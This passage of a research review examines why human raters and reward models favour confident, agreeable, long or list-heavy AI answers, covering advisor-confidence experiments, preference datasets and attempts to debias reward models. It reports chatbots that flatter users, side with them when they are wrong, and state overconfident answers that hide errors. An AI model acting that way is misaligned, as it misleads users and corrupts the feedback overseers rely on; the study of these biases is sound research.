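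It is unclear how far these findings apply to paid raters. A user who clicks "thumbs up" is rating an answer to her own question, much like Cheng's live-chat participants. A contractor who reads a stranger's question may not share the stranger's opinion, so an answer that flatters the stranger might not appeal to her. However, Naveed and Fain note evidence that preference datasets can also favour agreement with the user.

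### When people notice

People can recognise sycophancy when it is blatant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. If ratings are normally distributed, a random user of a highly sycophantic chatbot would give a higher sycophancy rating than a random user of a restrained one about 95% of the time.

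Some people also rate a chatbot lower for agreeing with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, participants found an already complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it also adopted their opinions. Users in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) lost trust in a model that went along with factual errors. One participant in the study of opinionated chatbots found hers unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Some interviewees in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, complained of "pandering" and of a "yes man". Others valued the affirmation, often because they had no one else to give it.

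In several of these cases, the sycophancy came with a visible sign, such as a string of compliments, a factual error or a sudden change of mind. A single agreeable answer may contain none of these. Cheng's participants described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. To detect the sycophancy, they would have needed to know what the AI told the other person in the dispute. Naveed and Fain ran this check on 1,591 conflicts, each written from both sides. In 25% of them, the default model told each party that they were not at fault. The strongly sycophantic persona did so in 63%.

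Warning people that an AI may be sycophantic modestly lowers their ratings of it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less willing to use it again.

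The banners did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. But the contrast in the paper's title is less clear than it sounds, because the banners reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to some of the significant effects on trust. The evidence is stronger that the longer banner did not make people more willing to repair the conflict. Its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.1 standard deviations.

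## What changes when people learn whether advice was right

People who follow a confident advisor often find out later whether he was right, which might change their opinion of him. Psychologists have two rival hypotheses about the effect. One is that the confidence heuristic always holds, so people keep treating the more confident advisor as the better one. The other, the calibration hypothesis, is that confidence improves people's opinion of an advisor only until they see his mistakes, and then lowers it. Both predict the same behaviour when people don't learn whether the advice was right, so only experiments with feedback can distinguish them.

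### Witnesses caught in a mistake

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested the calibration hypothesis with invented court cases. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness got a detail wrong, saying that the thief left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim remembered.

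Students found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one when there was no error, but less credible when there was an error. Each version had only about a dozen students, but a second experiment with 103 people found the same reversal. They read two witnesses' conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the more confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so people must have taken them as evidence about the witnesses themselves.

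MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explained this reversal in 2008 with what they called a presumption of calibration. Without evidence to the contrary, people assume that someone's confidence matches how likely he is to be right, so they initially find a confident witness more credible. Once they learn he was sure of something false, they give less weight to his confidence about everything else. An unsure witness loses less credibility from the same mistake because he never claimed to be certain.

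People also consider whether a speaker had good reason to be confident. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) gives the example of a witness who identifies the wrong person because he didn't know about an identical twin. In the paper's experiments, participants regained trust in speakers who had been confident and wrong if their evidence was strong, and lost trust in speakers who had been confident and right if their evidence was weak. Chatbot users often can't tell whether a confident answer comes from a good source or a lucky guess.

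### Confident advisors with and without feedback

In the court cases, people read about strangers and had no decision of their own to make. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) gave people a better chance of winning $100 if they were accurate, and measured how they rated an advisor and how much weight they gave his advice.

In Study 1, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They assigned a probability to each ten-pound range, saw which range an advisor favoured and how sure he was, and could then revise their estimate. They believed the advisor had seen a full-body picture.

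Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Two were 95% sure on average and two were 30% sure. In each pair, one advisor was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every advisor gave correct advice without stating his confidence, and participants got no feedback. They then rated the advisor's credibility on a five-point scale:

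| Advisor's record on the first five photographs | 95% sure | 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

These ratings support the calibration hypothesis. Confidence helped the accurate advisor and hurt the inaccurate one.

The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the advisors' confidence made no detectable difference. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, suggest this is because each advisor was either always right or always wrong while participants were getting feedback, so participants gained nothing by also tracking the advisor's confidence.

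The figure of 0.54 may also overstate the influence of the inaccurate advisors. Sah and colleagues used absolute differences, so someone who moved ten pounds away from the advice scored the same as someone who moved ten pounds towards it. People who had learned that their advisor was inaccurate might well have moved away from the advice.

#### When feedback is missing or costs something

Study 2 had 377 participants and five photographs. One group learned after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, and another received no feedback. A third group could buy this feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph and could earn at most two tickets on each. The table shows average credibility ratings and weights of advice. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

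| | Free feedback | No feedback | Feedback for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility, 95% sure against 30% sure | 3.40 and 3.62* | 3.54 and 3.20 | No significant difference |
| Credibility, right against wrong | 4.34 and 2.69 | 3.34 and 3.40* | 3.35 and 3.06 |
| Weight, 95% sure against 30% sure | 0.72 and 0.63* | 0.93 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.54 |
| Weight, right against wrong | 0.82 and 0.53 | 0.77 and 0.79* | No significant difference |

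With free feedback, people judged advisors mostly by accuracy, and they again gave their lowest ratings to the advisor who was confident and wrong. Without feedback, they couldn't tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, and they rated the confident ones higher and followed them more. Feedback also helped in Jaquiery and Yeung's dates task. People without it were evenly split between the advisor who agreed with them and the accurate one, while people with it strongly preferred the accurate one.

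People without feedback were more cautious in rating the confident, accurate advisor. They gave him 3.54 on average, while people who could see that he was right gave him 4.41. The two groups still followed his advice about equally (0.89 and 0.84).

This caution would not stop a reward model from learning to favor confident answers, because people without feedback still rated confident advisors above unsure ones, by about half a standard deviation according to the reported statistics. Under the assumptions used earlier for the financial planner's style, raters would prefer the confident answer about 64% of the time, regardless of which was right, which corresponds to a reward gap of just under 0.6 points. The real gap is probably smaller for most pairs of chatbot answers, because few differ as much as "95% sure" and "30% sure".

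### Confidence and the wish to check

In the group that could buy feedback, 44% of people did so at least once. Those with an unsure advisor bought it for 32% of photographs, and those with a confident advisor for 13%. The advisor's accuracy made no difference to how much they bought.

Some of this reluctance was sensible. The feedback came after the final estimate, so it could only help with later photographs, and feedback on the fifth couldn't help at all. People who assume that an advisor's confidence matches his accuracy also have less reason to check him when he is confident. They would expect to find an error 5% of the time if he is 95% sure, and 70% of the time if he is 30% sure.

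People need feedback to find out whether confident advisors are more accurate. If they skip it because an advisor sounds sure, they are least likely to catch the advisors who are sure and wrong. People who bought no feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42. Those who bought some weighted the two almost equally (0.67 and 0.68). People chose whether to buy feedback, so it may not have caused all of this difference.

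Real chatbot conversations provide weaker evidence of the same tendency. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Of the features they studied, only uncertain wording was associated with users checking an answer more than challenging it, and the association was small. The wording may not have caused this, since chatbots may express more doubt on questions that people would check anyway.

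Showing people more detail about an AI's uncertainty can make them check its answers less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people hard medical questions and showed them AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web before deciding. Those who saw no information about uncertainty searched on about 34% of questions. Those who saw a diagram with a separate uncertainty score for each step of the argument searched on about 25%, and also felt less confident in their own answers. Perhaps they treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Their final answers were about as accurate as those of the group that saw no uncertainty information.

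### When feedback does not correct people

Sah's inaccurate advisors were wrong every time, so their errors were easy to notice. Price and Stone's students also saw how well their financial advisors had done, but still tended to prefer the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues point out that both advisors always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one was about 15 percentage points more confident. When a stock moved as both had predicted, the overconfident advisor's forecast looked more accurate. With no money at stake, the students may also have paid less attention to the results.

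#### Correcting for an advisor's overconfidence

Suppose an advisor is right 75% of the time when he says he is 90% sure. A listener who has noticed this should treat his "90%" as 75% and prefer a well-calibrated advisor who says 80%. Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people make this kind of correction.

The 60 participants watched pairs of fictional players say which of two pictures showed an alien and how confident they were. Participants saw the right answer after each of 120 rounds, and regularly saw a summary of each player's accuracy and average confidence. They then had to bet on new rounds in which the players disagreed, without seeing the pictures.

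When the players were equally confident but one was more accurate, people gave the more accurate player an advantage worth about 13 points of confidence, close to the 15 points that the difference in accuracy justified. When the players were equally accurate but one was overconfident, people on average did not correct for the overconfidence, although individuals varied widely. The experiment was small, and some participants may have read the confidence scale differently from how the researchers intended.

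#### Optimism about poor advisors

Feedback may also fail because people explain away an advisor's mistakes. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, Leong and Zaki analysed data from 26 people who watched three advisors predict whether a stock would rise or fall. The advisors were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Before each prediction, participants bet on whether it would be correct, and afterwards they saw the result. They made 36 bets on each advisor.

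| Advisor's accuracy | Bets that he would be right | Accuracy people estimated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 58% |
| 25% | 23% | 21% |

The bets make people's optimism look larger than it was. Betting for or against the 50% advisor wins half the time, so people lost nothing by betting on him too often. Their estimates of his accuracy were only eight points too high, and they were not optimistic about the worst advisor at all. But when they later predicted a stock themselves, they followed the 50% advisor's recommendations 68% of the time, which cost them money because the stock's recent trend was a better guide.

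Leong and Zaki compared two models of how people learn from results. In the first, people start with an opinion about the advisor's accuracy and update it by Bayes' rule, giving each result its proper weight. In the second, they discount results that contradict their current opinion. If they think the advisor is better than chance and he makes a mistake, the model replaces the true probability of that mistake with

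$$(1-b)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid a) + b\,P(\text{right} \mid a), \qquad b = |\hat{a} - 0.5|$$

Here $a$ is a possible value for the advisor's accuracy, and $\hat{a}$ is the person's current estimate of that accuracy. The further this estimate is from 50%, the more the person discounts evidence against it.

For example, the average participant seems to have started with an estimate of about 0.62, which gives $b = 0.12$. An advisor who is right 30% of the time makes a mistake 3.5 times as often as one who is right 80% of the time (70% against 20%). With the discount, these probabilities become 65% and 27%. A mistake is then only 2.4 times as likely from the worse advisor, so it counts against an advisor less than it should.

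The second model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better. Neither initial optimism nor discounting is enough by itself to produce the lasting bias. People who start out optimistic but learn properly correct their opinion, and people who start without a favourable opinion have no optimism to maintain.

#### Passing on the ratings

Leong and Zaki also tested whether ratings from earlier users would help. One group of people recruited online gave the advisors star ratings after watching their results, and a second group saw the average ratings before starting. The advisor who was right 50% of the time averaged 2.97 stars out of five. The second group bet on him 65% of the time, compared with 58% in the first group.

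The researchers concluded that the ratings had spread and exaggerated the optimism. But 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of a one-to-five scale, which seems fair for an advisor who is right half the time. Perhaps the second group took three stars to mean "fairly good". That group rated the advisor lower at the end, at 2.68 stars, so the exaggeration appeared in their bets but not in their ratings.

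#### Confidence that is hard to disprove

People may also fail to punish overconfidence if the advisor never put it into words. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people evaluated possible colleagues or advisors who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner, such as posture and tone of voice. Both kinds of confidence improved their evaluations at first. After learning that a confident person had performed badly, people rated him below a cautious person if he had stated his confidence, but still above a cautious person if he had only shown it. He lost this advantage when his manner clearly referred to a particular claim that turned out to be false.

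Once people know the right answer, they can easily see that a chatbot was wrong, whether it claimed to be certain or simply stated its answer. A professional tone and tidy headings cannot be disproved in this way, so they might still appeal to readers who have found a mistake. These experiments did not test written advice with these features.

### What raters can find out, and at what cost

How easily a rater can find out whether advice was right depends on the question. A programmer who can run a chatbot's code in a few seconds gets feedback with almost no effort, while a rater reading a prediction about someone's back pain gets none. For Anna's tax question, getting feedback mostly takes the rater's own time.

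A rater's situation differs from that of Sah's third group in two ways. She can check an answer before rating it, so the information is useful immediately, whereas Sah's participants bought it for later. But Sah's participants earned more if their estimates were accurate, while a rater paid per answer earns less per hour if she checks.

Verifying AI answers can be expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), researchers paid about $7.50 to have each claim in AI answers verified from scratch, apparently by three people. At that price, verifying an answer with ten claims would cost about $75.

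Checking a citation takes less work because someone has already found the source. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators received $1.00 for evaluating an answer with citations and $0.38 for one without. Both rates were meant to equal $15 an hour, and an answer with citations took about four minutes. A rater who spent that long on every answer but received only $0.38 for each would earn $5.70 an hour. Four minutes is also longer than the three minutes that some of Google's contractors reportedly had.

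Advice on some subjects is hard to check even with money and time. The annotators for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) were academics and graduate students familiar with fact-checking, and they spent most of their time collecting and judging evidence. In fields such as genetics and astronomy, they struggled even to search for good evidence without specialist knowledge.

#### How often people check

There seem to be no published counts of how often paid raters look up facts, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary users and study participants. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on every chatbot tested. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was still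 high, including with a system whose references were less accurate.

Surveys give a similar impression. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI content. People may misremember or misreport their habits, and someone who never checks a recipe may still check a drug dose.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which sites 199 people visited while answering six questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the particular answer. Some always checked and others never did. If raters behave the same way, an average checking rate of 30% may come from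 a few raters who check nearly everything and many who check nothing.

Checking did not always help. In the same study, people who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, but people who searched the web did not. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no uncertainty scores agreed with about half of the AI's wrong answers, even though they had a search panel beside each question.

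#### From one session to months of rating

Sah's participants judged one advisor over five photographs, while a rater may read thousands of answers over several months. The result without feedback probably applies to raters better than the others do, because a rater learns little about accuracy from reading more answers if she never finds out which ones were right. With feedback, she might learn more from long experience than Sah's participants did from five photographs. But Stanciu and Fiser's participants saw 120 results and still didn't correct for overconfidence, so practice alone may not be enough. A rater also may not know which model wrote an answer, and developers keep changing the models, so she could have trouble tracking how accurate any of them is.

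Raters can also get feedback on whether they agree with researchers or other raters. But if those people don't know the right answer either and prefer confident answers, a rater who marks down a confident mistake will learn only that she disagreed with them.

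## What ratings and reward models favour in AI answers

If a reward model scores confident answers too highly, raters may have preferred such answers, or the model may have learned a pattern from the ratings that the raters didn't intend. Better-informed raters would help if the problem is their preferences, but might do little if it is what the model learned. To tell which it is, researchers need to know both how people rate AI answers and how reward models score them.

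### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined what affects ratings of overall quality. One group of crowdworkers scored AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

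The crowdworkers also had trouble separating particular errors from their general impression. When they saw a text that the AI had written for a different request, they marked it as containing more factual errors, although being irrelevant did not make it any less accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the AI models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, more so in assertive texts and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary texts, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

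This is good evidence that an assertive tone hides mistakes, though the researchers knew their own hypothesis when they checked the texts. It is weaker evidence that people prefer an assertive tone. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but good texts may simply sound more assertive. The AI models in the experiment are long out of date, but the findings about crowdworkers are probably less dated, because a rater who doesn't look things up is in much the same position today.

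### A penalty for hedges but no bonus for certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges and emphatic phrases in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. They expected raters to favour emphatic answers, but found no such preference. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the answers raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, and hedges in 4.47% and 5.02%.

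In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers about 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged answers about 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones, although the first two figures suggest the two should be chosen about equally often. These penalties are small, since by the reward formula from the first section, a 9% difference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

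Raters may also have had good reason to reject hedged answers, which were wrong more often than unhedged ones in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, so some of the penalty for hedging may be a penalty for mistakes. One of their four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name and may not record human choices.

Newer evidence shows that hedges themselves can lower people's opinion of an answer. Poelitz and colleagues showed participants the same AI moves in a puzzle game, with the same descriptions, either with or without a hedge. On the moves selected for hedging, participants' estimates of correctness were 17 points lower with the hedge, which must have caused the drop because nothing else differed. The hedge also made their estimates more accurate, because all of those moves were wrong.

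Evidence on added certainty is mixed. In Zhou's user experiment, 25 people relied on plain and emphatic openings about equally often, nearly 90% of the time. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw an AI system's verdict on whether someone was lying. When the system was more confident, people's own judgments were closer to its verdict if that verdict was "truthful" but further from it if it was "deceptive", by similar amounts. Perhaps they were reluctant to call someone a liar on a machine's word. The experiment measured whether people went along with the verdict, not how they rated it, but it suggests that the effect of confidence depends on what the advice is.

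### How much raters reward agreement

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset, HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. The model GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

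$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature matters when all the others are equal.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choices, although its exact rank varied with the analysis. The crowdworkers were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. But no single feature changed the chance that they preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24 points.

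The weight for agreement is meant to show the effect of agreeing with the user when two answers are equally truthful. However, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so the analysis controls for truthfulness only as far as GPT-4's judgements were accurate. The analysis also doesn't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that separation. They analysed HH-RLHF again, along with Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from people comparing answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the user's claim) and judged whether the claim was valid. In the researchers' checks, the grader matched human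 judgements about 92% of the time on whether an answer's agreement with the user was inappropriate.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Share preferring the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These results confirm that raters favour agreement a little, but they don't fit the idea that raters simply like flattery. The first column minus the third gives the net preference for agreement. For valid factual claims, where agreeing was right, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena.

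The Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only acted as though they had written the requests. This fits the suspicion that people may like agreement more when an answer agrees with them than when it agrees with someone else. But the datasets also contain different questions and AI models, so the comparison can't establish that the voters' role caused the difference. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers still favoured agreement on contested moral and interpersonal claims, by a net 14.7 points.

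Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold length, tone and other features constant, so the more agreeable answers in their data may have been better in other ways. Both analyses still suggest a small average preference for agreement. This preference can be much larger when people ask about their own conduct and are in the wrong.

#### Convincing answers to misconceptions

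Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access saw a user's false belief and two answers, one that convincingly endorsed it and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The false beliefs were not the crowdworkers' own, so the wrong answers didn't flatter them. The crowdworkers must have found some false arguments more convincing than true ones. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people struggle to recognise errors they can't look up, and is weaker evidence that they like being agreed with.

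### Length, lists and citations

Raters also favour qualities other than confidence and agreement. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. People tended to prefer longer answers, though the preference was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. They also preferred answers that cited more sources.

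For about 800 conversations, an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Answers with supporting citations were more popular (a weight of 0.29), and so were answers with irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. People therefore seem to have given credit for citations without opening them, which fits with how rarely people in other studies clicked on references. The link is only a correlation, and a chatbot that cites too much may also do more research.

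*What's In My Human Feedback?* and its earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, used an algorithm to find the features of answers that best predicted people's choices, rather than choosing features in advance. The earlier version reports that in six datasets, five to ten features accounted for much of what raters' choices revealed. One such feature was having several paragraphs under headers. The later version covers seven datasets and also finds that a small number of features matter most.

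Headers and extra paragraphs can be useful, and someone following a recipe probably wants the steps in a list. One can't say how much of the preference for long, tidy answers is a mistake without knowing whether the answers were correct.

#### When a rating records no preference

All these analyses assume that people prefer the answer they choose. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no opinion and make one up because they were asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

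Random answers would pull every preference towards 50% and make real biases look smaller. But these raters were inconsistent in a particular direction, which could also make them appear to share a preference. They were judging harm, not the quality of advice.

### How reward models respond to stated confidence

Experiments on reward models can be much cleaner, because researchers can change one sentence and see how the score changes. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a standard test set. They chose the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

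In tests, reward models consistently gave the same answer more reward when it came with a high score than with a low one, whether or not the answer was good. After the researchers put high scores on the worse answers and low scores on the better ones, the models picked the worse answers much more often.

The reward models can't have learned this bias directly from raters, because rating datasets rarely contain such scores. They may have generalised from raters' preference for confident wording. Or they may score "Confidence: 9" as if it were a mark out of ten, since such marks are common in internet text and high ones usually go with good things.

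Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores, so that it learns to reward high confidence on the answers raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. This needs no new ratings or correct answers, but if raters chose a wrong answer for its tone, the reward model still learns to reward high confidence in it.

The other repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output while developers train the chatbot:

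$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0.5. A good answer with a reward of 1 gets 1.4 if the stated confidence is 90% and 0.6 if it is 10%. A poor answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.4 at 90% and 0.4 at 10%. Overconfidence therefore lowers the chatbot's reward, provided the reward model scores good answers higher than poor ones.

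Both repairs reduced calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, in two small chatbots. On school maths problems, for example, training with the retrained reward model cut one chatbot's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with ordinary preference training.

### Hedged, longer and agreeable answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four strong recent ones and an older one, DeBERTa, on questions with known answers. To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the right answer and measured how often it still got a higher reward than an unhedged wrong answer.

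In another test, they lengthened correct answers to maths problems without changing the result. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward model could otherwise get right. The table shows the results, with changes in percentage points.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the right answer is hedged | Change when the right answer is longer | Sides with a user who is wrong |
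|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −9.4 | +34.2 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −30.6 | −11.8 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −23.1 | −13.9 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −22.6 | −25.0 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −27.1 | −7.5 | 31% |

Hedging lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, gave the hedged right answer a higher reward than the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

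It is sensible to reward a plain right answer more than a hedged one. A wrong answer should score higher with a hedge, because the hedge at least warns the reader, but the reward models usually scored the hedged version lower. One exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which gave the hedged wrong answer the higher reward 63% of the time on a set of trivia questions.

All these hedges expressed the speaker's self-doubt. Fein's hedging test did not include stated chances, which people rated more favourably in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

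Zhou and colleagues had earlier reported an apparently far larger penalty. They gave DeBERTa questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The gap of almost six points between plain and hedged openings implies that people would prefer the plain version over 99% of the time, but the difference in the ratings was only about 9%.

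But openings without an answer are nothing like DeBERTa's training data. Fein and colleagues gave the same reward model complete answers. When they compared a wrong answer with and without a hedge, the hedged version won between 27% and 39% of the time, which would be very unlikely if a hedge always lowered the score by six points. Zhou's scores therefore probably exaggerate how much the penalty grew between the raters and the reward model.

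#### Correcting for length too strongly

DeBERTa chose the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was long but did no better than chance when it was short, probably because it was rewarding length itself. The four newer models preferred the wrong answer more often when the right one was long.

Developers trained these newer models on data they had curated to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected. The penalty is somewhat reasonable, because the long versions averaged 477 words for a school maths problem, but a reward model shouldn't score a wrong answer above a right one just because the right one is long.

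#### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tried to repair these biases inside the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the reward from it. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, $p$, that roughly represents hedging. They scaled it to length 1 and removed that part of each answer's list:

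$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After this change, hedging the right answer altered accuracy by less than four points in every model. The average score on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. In most tests, the repaired models gave plain answers a higher reward when they had picked the right answer, and hedged answers a higher reward when they hadn't. The models already contained the information needed to do this, but the penalty for hedging had masked it.

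The same method reduced the length biases. It did not work for agreement, because making the reward models side less often with users who were wrong also made them side less often with users who were right. Agreeing with someone and being correct seem to overlap in the models' internal representations. This may be because people are often right in ordinary conversations, so an assistant that agrees with them is often right too.

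Sharma and colleagues found a related problem in the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a convincing endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. But a correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, and even for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher only 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore seems to reflect the lack of an explanation rather than a preference for agreement. The comparison also favoured the endorsements, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

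### People and reward models on the same answers

Tests of reward models alone can't show whether people would have chosen differently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices people and models made between the same pairs of answers. An AI model rewrote answers so that one version was longer, or had more lists, jargon, flattery or vague statements, but was otherwise as similar as possible to the other. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted.

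Four reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. For comparison, tossing a coin would produce disagreement half the time. The results varied by feature:

- For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They favoured vague and technical answers much more than people did.
- For lists, they disagreed in only about 13% of pairs. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, and people liked them about as much.
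- For flattery, the models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they still disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs.

The figures for flattery are compatible, because people and a reward model can choose flattering answers equally often but on different pairs. If each picks the flattering answer half the time, independently of the other, they will disagree on about half the pairs. A developer who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the reward model matched people's preferences exactly.

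To see where the biases came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train these reward models. When only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The training data therefore showed a clear preference for lists but only a very slight one for jargon.

To reduce the bias, the researchers added training examples that contradict it. They took an answer that people had rejected, rewrote it to be vaguer or wordier, and trained the reward model to score it below the answer people had chosen. This lowered average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. The largest drops were for vagueness, at about 23 points, and jargon, at about 17.

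Disagreement rose slightly, by about five points for lists and four for flattery. The reward models had not been overrating these features compared with people, so training against lists and flattery pushed the scores too far the other way. As with length, a correction can do harm if nobody first checks the direction of the error.

### Language models as judges

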